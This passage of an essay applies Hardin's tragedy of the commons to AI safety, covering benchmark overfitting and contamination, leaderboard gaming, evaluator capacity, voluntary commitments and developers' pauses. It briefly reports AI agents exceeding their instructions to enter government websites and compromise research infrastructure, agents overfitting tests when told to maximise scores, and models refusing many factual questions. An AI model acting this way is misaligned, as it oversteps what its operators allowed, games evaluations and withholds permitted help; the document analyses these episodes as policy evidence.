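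Confirmations barely reduce the test's usefulness under this scheme. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out questions, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of the number of questions. The scheme assumes that developers have training data of the same kind as the test. They may not have such data for some tests, such as one of whether a model will deceive its operators.

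*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The rule releases a new score only if it beats the last released score by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a series of submissions might go like this.

| Submission | Actual score on the test | Score the developer sees |
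|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71% |

The developer cannot tell that submission 2 was better than submission 3. This defeats the random-answer trick, which relies on differences of a fraction of a point. Blum and Hardt ran a practical attack against the Ladder and the ordinary scoring used by Kaggle, which hosts such competitions. Kaggle's scores rapidly became less accurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true values. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the two methods' leaderboards did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

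The bound on the Ladder's error grows as the cube root of (ln *k*)/*n*. For a test of 10,000 questions, again ignoring constants, the three rates compare as follows.

| Queries | All chosen in advance | Each depends on earlier scores | With the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At 100 queries, the Ladder hardly improves on the worst case. At 10,000, an ordinary test could be worthless, while the Ladder's scores would still be informative. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard but not for a regulator who wants to know how a particular model did.

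A tester can go further and say only whether each new model beat the previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried this with AI agents that designed and trained models. Each agent could make up to 50 queries and stopped after seven improvements. There are about 14 million ways to place the last six improvements among the 49 queries after the first, which is few enough to limit how much luck can inflate the agent's score. With 5,000 test examples, the seventh improvement's score is, with high probability, within 4.7 percentage points of its true value. The agents did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores.

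The basic version of the Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with *M* accounts can force the tester to use about *M* times as many questions to get the same accuracy. A developer could do the same by submitting through subsidiaries or contractors, so the tester needs to know who is behind each submission.

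The other loophole appears when a test reports several criteria, as safety tests usually do. A model can set a record on some mixture of criteria even if its average is unremarkable, and each record releases more information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the number of questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until the Ladder's advantage is gone. They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks. The attacker reached an undeserved first place in 95% of trials when the benchmark revealed results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, and in 49% when it revealed only new records on the overall average. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

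### How much wear happens in practice

For years, researchers reused tests far more than theory advised, with surprisingly little harm. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Every model did worse on the new images, and the drop equaled about five years of progress. But models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and the researchers traced the drop mainly to slight differences between the old and new images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

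One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best and so run an informal Ladder of their own. Bertran and colleagues tested another, that successful designs are simple. After an agent had used a test to develop a good model, they summarised the model's design in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent that had seen neither the test nor the original code could largely match the result from the summary. A summary that short cannot contain many quirks of a particular test. When the researchers gave agents the test data and told them to maximise their scores at all costs, the agents overfitted badly, and the gains disappeared in the fresh agents' versions.

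Ordinary research may therefore degrade tests less than the worst case. But the older evidence comes from a time when researchers knew what their models had trained on. Language models train on huge collections of web text, so nobody outside the company that built a model can be sure which test questions its training data included. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares ranking these models to ranking students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees.

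Recent studies disagree about how much this matters. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original test questions and again on paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on one test's questions fell 17 places on that test. Xiao and Cheng conclude that most models have seen the questions to a similar degree, which raises all the scores but barely changes the models' order.

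But their models date from the era of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported tests of four newer Chinese models that the developers had released before the final stages of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its input, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one problem. It had the highest average of the four over 20 tests, but when the researchers gave no credit for questions it had reproduced, its average fell by 16.6 points and it came last. Two of the other models lost less than 2 points each.

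The two findings are compatible, because contamination reorders a ranking when some models have much more of it than others. Xiao and Cheng studied a group in which the differences were small. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* covers only four models, so it cannot show how common large differences have become. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with a public half and a private half, gives some reassurance. Across 47 model configurations, scores on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public half, though the benchmark was new and had had little time to leak.

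How models rank against each other often does not matter for safety. A buyer choosing between models may only need to know which is better, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether it crosses a threshold. If every model has memorised the right response to a set of dangerous requests, the ranking could be perfect while all the models remain unsafe on unpublished requests. Xiao and Cheng's and Recht's reassurances about rankings do not cover this case.

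OpenAI has already had to replace a test that it used partly for safety. It tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that a widely used programming test was "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one. The Chinese version, *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量前沿程式設計能力* (2026), adds that OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Some of the test's problems therefore came from poor upkeep, which limiting its use would not have fixed.

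### What private testing does to credibility

Developers can also damage a test by choosing which results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their prompt, and the site turns millions of these votes, or "battles", into scores. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4.

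Picking the best of many scores favours luck. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated picking the best score, but they report the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

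The site's operator, LMArena, disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and says that all providers may test privately if there is capacity. LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depends on an assumed spread of scores, and that it combines luck with the legitimate benefit of finding a version that really is better. The effect of luck fades as new users vote, because the site keeps receiving new prompts.

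LMArena is right about the simulation, but the overlapping margins do not refute the complaint, because a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that uncertainty. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would at first score about 20 points too high. Even LMArena's figure of 11 points could be enough to pass a rival or two, since four models fitted into a gap of 17. The advantage is temporary, but a ranking gets the most attention in the weeks after a release. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it.

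Hardin's reasoning fits credibility best. The company that publishes a lucky score gets the publicity, but people come to doubt every score on the site. If the publicity is worth 1 to that company and the loss of trust does 3 units of harm, split equally among five companies, the company gains 0.4 and the group loses 2, as with the five herdsmen. Honest developers cannot avoid the harm either, because the public tends not to distinguish between one company's safety tests and another's.

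Singh and colleagues recommended a strict limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. LMArena chose a milder rule. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as "provisional" until the released model had received another 2,000 votes. Such a label imposes no penalty, but it removes part of the reward for testing many versions.

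### Evaluators' time

Safety tests also need people to run them. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from frontier developers, fine them up to 3% of global turnover and evaluate their models. Stan reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time.

Whether 36 people are too few depends on how long a test takes and when the models arrive. If a thorough evaluation takes six people four weeks, the unit could run six at once and, with no holidays or other duties, 78 in a year. That might be enough if developers spread out their releases, but they tend not to. Singh and colleagues describe a week in November 2024 when Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st. If eight models arrived in the same week, the unit would have to make two wait four weeks or test all eight less thoroughly.

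Evaluators' time is much like compute, so the rules for allocating pooled compute, including bidding with credits, should work here too. But while members of a full compute pool have to wait, a developer that is under no obligation to wait for busy evaluators may release its model without the test. Any resulting harm then falls on the public, whereas the losses in Hardin's example were shared among the herdsmen.

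### Methods and findings

Once a developer publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, other developers can free ride on it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets will produce too little safety for this reason. This is the opposite of the problem Hardin described, in which a shared resource is overused.

Suppose a new testing method would cost 10 to develop and be worth 6 to each of five developers. It would be worth 30 to the group, but no developer would pay for it alone. If it were worth 12 to one of them, that developer would pay for it and the rest would benefit for free. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, but it might also describe a large AI company that has many models to test and a lot to lose from an accident. The prediction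 that developers will underinvest is therefore less certain for a few large companies than for many small ones.

Publishing safety work can sometimes do harm. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some of it also makes models more capable, so a developer may have commercial or security reasons to keep a finding secret, in which case the finding is no longer a public good. Shared datasets also need upkeep. Copying a dataset does not use it up, as Garrido-Merchán observes, but somebody has to do the work of curating, documenting and hosting it.

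In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and in August both published the results. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to allow the tests. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, apparently because they were uncertain of the answers.

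This was a trade in which each company spent staff time testing a rival's models and had its own tested in return, so neither could benefit without contributing. Publishing the results then made them a public good. But the exercise was a pilot and required fairly little of either company. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could embarrass their developer but not delay a release. Sending test questions to a competitor's servers also risks making the questions less useful as tests, and that risk would grow if the companies repeated the exchange with the same questions.

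### Where Hardin's model applies

Hardin's model fits the credibility of testing well, because a company that abuses it keeps the gain while everyone shares the loss, and there is no practical way to exclude anyone from the industry's reputation. The model also fits test questions that are already public, but it fits a held-out test set only when feedback passes from one developer to another and the tester does not ration it. A tester that controls the questions can usually prevent the problem by limiting what it reveals, even if developers do not hold back. Evaluators' time is a club good that can become crowded, and queuing developers fairly matters more than preventing ruin from overuse.

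Methods and findings pose a provision problem, and rules against overuse would make it worse by discouraging people from using knowledge that costs nothing to share. Test sets have this problem too, because even a perfectly rationed one eventually has to be replaced. A developer that pays for new questions must keep them from its own engineers for its scores to be meaningful. Unless its rivals also paid for questions, it would be buying a test that is more useful to them than to itself.

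## Whether voluntary restraint fails among AI developers

Hardin's first objection to appeals to conscience was that those who ignore them gradually outnumber those who heed them. Among companies, differences in growth could have the same effect. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that does not. The slower developer then has less revenue, attracts less investment, buys fewer chips and finishes its next model later too. Careful developers could end up with a small share of the market even if none of them became less careful.

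Suppose two developers start with equal computing capacity. One is careful and holds back, so its capacity grows 1.6-fold a year while its rival's doubles. After four years, the careful developer has 6.6 times its original capacity and the rival has 16 times, so the careful developer's share of their joint capacity has fallen from 50% to 29%. After ten years, its share would be about 10%.

The managers of the careful company can also make this calculation. In Hardin's later version of the argument, restrained users stop holding back once they see that they are losing out. A company might stop earlier, because its managers expect to lose out.

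### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that restraint slows a company down year after year, that nobody rewards it, and that rivals do not copy it. The result changes considerably if any of these assumptions is false.

| What is different | Careful developer's yearly growth | Rival's yearly growth | Careful developer's share after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6-fold | 2-fold | 29% |
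| Restraint costs little | 1.9-fold | 2-fold | 45% |
| Restraint is a single two-week halt | 2-fold, apart from the halt | 2-fold | 49% |
| Staff and customers reward restraint | 2.1-fold | 2-fold | 55% |
| The rival copies the restraint | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 50% |

A one-time setback matters much less to a company than restraint that slows its growth every year. After a two-week halt, the careful developer stays about 3% smaller than its rival but falls no further behind. If both developers accept the yearly slowdown, neither gains on the other, and their joint capacity grows 6.6-fold over the four years instead of 11.3-fold.

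### The "Race to the Top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes the assumptions about rewards and copying. He argues that a company can use "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices, and calls this the Race to the Top. Many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

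Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom. He sees a tension in his own strategy, because the leading company has the most influence over the others, but taking the lead also speeds up the field.

There is some evidence that AI developers copy each other's safety commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to add stricter safeguards if its models gained certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops to monitor Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Two months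 later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside organisations. By then the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, had recommended similar steps, so competition for recruits may not be the only explanation.

These examples count against the claim that restraint never spreads. But publishing a policy or giving evaluators a desk costs little compared with leaving chips idle or delaying a model. Before they join, recruits can see whether a company has a policy, but they can't easily see how much compute it uses for safety. The mechanism should therefore work best for practices that are visible and fairly inexpensive. In the same essay, Amodei proposes supplementing it with legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

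### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks AI companies can slow down without help. Amodei had asked in an essay for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. Sacks replied on X in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest course was for them to "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

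Sacks told Bloomberg that a company has a basic obligation to make its products safe and should not seek favours in return, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He was open to some narrow rules on transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

A company can slow down without anyone's permission, just as Hardin's herdsman could keep his extra animal off the pasture. Hardin's selection argument is that those who hold back lose ground to those who don't, and this can be true even when everyone is free to hold back.

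Liability is a better answer, because a developer that has to pay for the damage it causes gains less from carelessness. But courts usually act after the harm, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed everything it owns. Because a court imposes the penalty, restraint motivated by liability is also not entirely voluntary.

### Pledges made in 2023

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, report the models' limitations, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

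The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25, and Apple lowest, with 4, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores were worst for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero.

The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which face the strongest competition. This is some evidence against Hardin, since one might expect these companies to score lowest if restraint put companies at a competitive disadvantage. But they also have the most money for safety teams and the most journalists watching them.

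The scores for protecting model weights seem to support Hardin's argument better, since security is expensive and customers cannot see it. But companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements, and some of the 16 develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without disclosing how. They also could not tell whether the pledges changed what companies did. The study shows that the average company could document about half of what it had promised, but it does not establish that restraint failed on the other half.

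OpenAI's promise of compute is a clearer failure. In July 2023 it set up a team, called Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It broke up the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned.

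One of the six said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or almost nothing until the last year. This vagueness made it harder to prove a breach in any particular quarter.

The promise should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew. It covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, so if capacity doubled every year, that amount would have been a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. The team still did not receive the promised compute. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That suggests commercial pressure, although Kahn's sources do not establish that OpenAI diverted the chips in response to a particular rival.

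### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, by contrast, said openly that it was changing a commitment because of its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its policy now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

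Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

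This is close to the second stage of Hardin's later argument, except that Anthropic acted in advance. It wrote in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to the prospect of falling behind.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. It found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it might have needed later were also probably beyond any single company. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". If a safeguard is impossible, promising to pause until it is in place amounts to promising to stop, which Anthropic may never have intended.

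The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. This loss of trust harms the whole industry, as it does when one company publishes a lucky test score.

Of the cases here, Anthropic's is the clearest example of restraint that lasts only while the burden is small. The company kept the safeguards it had already introduced, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it could put these safeguards in place alone "at reasonable costs". But it gave up the promise that might have forced it to stop while others continued.

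### OpenAI's pauses

At the end of July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had partly done so. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had also restricted other research after the Hugging Face hack.

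OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone used compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not plan to charge customers for it. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI therefore accepted a cost that Anthropic, its closest rival, did not. The strictest version of Hardin's argument rules this out.

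The pause was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards planned for the release of Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried the company. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the middle of the month. It then paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. That pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

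On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

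In all three cases restraint lasted even though it was expensive, but only for weeks. Even if all of OpenAI's growth had stopped for two months while an equally large rival kept doubling its capacity every year, OpenAI's share of their combined capacity would have fallen only from 50% to 47%. The pauses therefore show that a leading developer can stop briefly by itself without falling far behind, but not that it would accept slower growth year after year.

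OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because its models had compromised part of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Hardin never denied that people restrain themselves out of self-interest, as a herdsman does when he keeps a sick cow out of the pasture because it would infect his own herd.

Employees were another reason for OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior staff. This supports Amodei's view that staff reward restraint, or at least punish companies that don't show it. But Freedman also thought that how long these efforts lasted would depend partly on "market pressures". Axios noted that both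 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, though OpenAI later said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

Both companies now say that restraint by individual developers is not enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly and for government measures that "shift incentives". They may be right, but a company that says it cannot slow down alone also has an excuse for not trying. OpenAI's own pauses weaken that excuse.

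### When restraint spreads in a model

The cases differ in how much people gave up by holding back and how dangerous the alternative looked. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) varies both in a mathematical model. In the model, 100 AI researchers form random groups of up to 20. Each researcher starts with 1 unit of wealth and either follows a safety norm, at a cost *c*, or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, there is a probability *r* that everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their wealth. Otherwise, they all keep what they have.

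Take a group of five that needs three cooperators, with a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss, *r* × *m*, of 0.5.

| Other members who cooperate | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On Hardin's pasture, a selfish user gains by adding an animal whatever the others do. Here, a selfish researcher gains by cooperating when exactly two others cooperate, because the third contribution saves the group. A selfish researcher therefore gains on average by cooperating if the chance of being decisive, multiplied by the expected loss, exceeds what the researcher gives up to cooperate.

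This explains why small groups do better. If half of the population cooperates, a member of a group of five that needs three cooperators has a 37.5% chance of being decisive. Multiplying that chance by 0.5 gives an expected benefit of 0.19, which is more than the cost of 0.1. In a group of 20 that needs ten cooperators, the chance falls to 17.6% and the benefit to 0.09, so defecting is the better choice.

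Strategies then spread by imitation. The model repeatedly picks two people at random, and the first may copy the second. Copying is more likely when the second person's strategy earns more, but people sometimes copy a worse strategy or change at random. Depending on the values of *c*, *r* and *m*, either nearly everyone ends up defecting or the population spends most of its time as a mixture of cooperators and defectors. In rare cases, nearly everyone cooperates. LaCroix and Mohseni found that cooperation does better when it requires little sacrifice, groups are small, and people believe that failure is likely and serious. It also generally does better when a smaller fraction of a group needs to cooperate. They recommend starting with modest agreements among volunteers, because a single demand is easier to accept than a long list.

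The model fits some of what developers have done. Anthropic kept its less burdensome safeguards and dropped a promise that could have been very burdensome. OpenAI accepted large burdens in 2026, after its own AI models had made the danger hard to ignore, whereas in 2023 many of the risks it was preparing for were still theoretical. The model leaves out the rewards that Amodei describes, which would make cooperation easier. It also assumes that anyone who promises to cooperate does so, which the Superalignment team's experience gives reason to doubt.

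A more serious difficulty is that each group in the model is harmed only by its own failure. Forming a small group would not protect careful developers from a dangerous AI system released by a careless developer outside it. To guard against that risk, the group has to include every frontier developer, however attractive a smaller group might be.

Anthropic fears that the least careful developer would set the pace, which also implies that nearly all developers must cooperate. Suppose all five members of the group must do so. If each of the other four has a 50% chance of cooperating, the chance that all four will is 1 in 16, and the expected benefit of cooperating is only 0.03, well below the 0.1 that a developer gives up by doing so. The benefit exceeds 0.1 only when each rival is more than about 67% likely to cooperate. Anthropic has promised to follow its recommendations for the industry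 where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it can hardly be confident about training runs that it cannot see.

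## What changes when users are few and can see one another

Hardin's herdsmen could see one another's cattle, but in his story nobody responded to an extra cow. There are few frontier AI developers, and if each could see what the others were doing, it could make its own restraint depend on theirs. A simple model shows how much this would help, and how quickly a developer would have to notice that a rival had stopped restraining itself.

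### Few users do less damage

Suppose *n* equal users share a resource. Each chooses a level of use, *x*, and total use is *X*. Each unit of use is worth *A* − *bX*, so its value falls by *b* whenever anyone adds a unit. A user therefore earns *x*(*A* − *bX*). The resource might be a crowded compute pool, or a team of evaluators whose work gets worse as they take on more. More loosely, *x* could be how fast a developer makes its models more capable, if a faster race leaves every developer worse off.

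A selfish user keeps adding units until the value of one more, *A* − *bX*, equals the value it would take from the user's other units, *bx*. Equal users all choose the same *x*, so *X* = *nx* and each uses *A*/(*b*(*n* + 1)). Each then earns *A*²/(*b*(*n* + 1)²). If the users decided together, they would maximize their total earnings, *X*(*A* − *bX*), by choosing *X* = *A*/(2*b*), which earns them *A*²/(4*b*). Selfish users together earn 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of that maximum.

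For example, with *A* = 84 and *b* = 1, six users do best together by using 7 units each, or 42 in total. Each unit is then worth 42, and each user earns 294. If they are selfish, they use 12 units each, a unit is worth 12, and each user earns 144, which is 49% of what they could have had. Two selfish users would keep 89%, and a hundred would keep 4%.

Having few users therefore helps even when nobody cooperates. But six selfish developers would still waste half the possible benefit, so they have good reason to look for an agreement.

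### When users meet again

Suppose the six users agree to take 7 units each every year, and a single breach ends the agreement for good. If one user cheats while the other five take their 35 units, the cheater does best by using 24.5 units, which earns about 600 that year instead of 294, a gain of about 306. The others then go back to selfish use, so the cheater earns 144 instead of 294 in every later year, a loss of 150 a year.

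Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the cheat cares about the future. Let *w* be the value today of receiving 1 next year. Losing 150 every year, starting next year, is then equivalent to losing 150*w*/(1 − *w*) today. If *w* is 0.6, that loss is 225, which is less than the 306 gained by cheating, so cheating is worthwhile. If *w* is 0.7, the loss is 350 and cheating is not worthwhile. The gain and the loss are equal when *w* is 306/(306 + 150), or about 0.67.

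The same calculation works for any number of users, *n*. A user earns *C* = *A*²/(4*bn*) a year by cooperating, *D* = *A*²(*n* + 1)²/(16*bn*²) by cheating, and *N* = *A*²/(*b*(*n* + 1)²) after the agreement collapses. Cooperation lasts if *w* is at least (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*), which simplifies to (*n* + 1)²/(*n*² + 6*n* + 1). This threshold is 0.53 for two users, 0.67 for six and 0.96 for a hundred.

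No outside authority enforces this agreement. The only penalty for breaking it is that the other users stop holding back too, which can be enough to deter them all when they are few and patient. This penalty is awkward for AI safety because a return to an unrestrained race would also endanger the public.

The model also measures only the benefit to users. Economists use the same equations for companies that sell in one market, where "restraint" means selling less to charge more. Companies can cooperate more easily when they are few and can see one another, whether or not anyone else benefits.

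### How soon a breach must come to light

So far we have assumed that the other users notice a breach within a year. If they take *T* years, the cheat earns *D* in each of those years before the penalty begins, and cooperation lasts only if *w* raised to the power *T* is at least the threshold.

With six users and a yearly weight of 0.6, cooperation fails if detection takes a year, because the weight is below the required 0.67. If detection takes six months, the weight over that period is the square root of 0.6, or 0.77, and cooperation lasts. The longest detection time that still allows cooperation is a little over nine months.

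| Users | Share of the best joint benefit that selfish users keep | Weight on next year needed for cooperation | Slowest detection that works if the yearly weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 0.53 | 15 months |
| 6 | 49% | 0.67 | 9 months |
| 100 | 4% | 0.96 | 4 weeks |

Monitoring also has to be accurate. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a false alarm ends the agreement. Cooperation is then less valuable, because it may collapse even if nobody cheats. This multiplies *w* by 0.9, so a weight of 0.7 becomes 0.63 and six users can no longer sustain the agreement. They could investigate before they react, but that gives a real cheat longer to profit.

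### Olson and Hardin on small groups

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), published three years before Hardin's essay, gave the classic account of why group size matters. Olson studied groups that need a shared good, such as workers who want a union. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so self-interested members don't contribute unless someone compels them or gives contributors a separate reward.

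A small group may manage without either. One member may provide the good alone, as in Blomquist and colleagues' "privileged" groups. In a slightly larger group, nobody would provide it alone, but members notice when someone fails to contribute and may respond. Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good. Frontier developers probably belong in this middle category for most purposes.

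In safety testing, Anthropic has begun to act like a group member willing to pay alone. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that it and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI from inside the companies that build it. The evaluators will examine Anthropic's own models, but rivals could later benefit from the trained staff and methods without having paid for them. Olson expected this pattern and wrote that smaller members of a group tend to exploit larger ones.

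Hardin eventually accepted that group size matters too. His Econlib entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, discusses the Hutterites, a Christian group in North America whose members live in colonies and own almost everything jointly. He wrote that as a colony approaches 150 people, members begin to contribute less than they can and demand more than they need. Below that size, shame can keep the system working.

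*Privatization and Privation on the Great Plains* gives some support for Hardin's claim that shame stops working at about 150 people. It puts the colonies at 70 to 130 people and describes them as flourishing, often wealthier than neighbouring farms. But this doesn't test his limit, because colonies of that size are below it, and Hardin's entry doesn't report how much people shirked in larger and smaller colonies.

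The entry *Commons, The* in the dictionary Lean Logic interprets Hardin as acknowledging that commons escape the tragedy when they are closed and their members manage them. That reading is generous, because Hardin also wrote, in the entry on the Hutterites, that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all".

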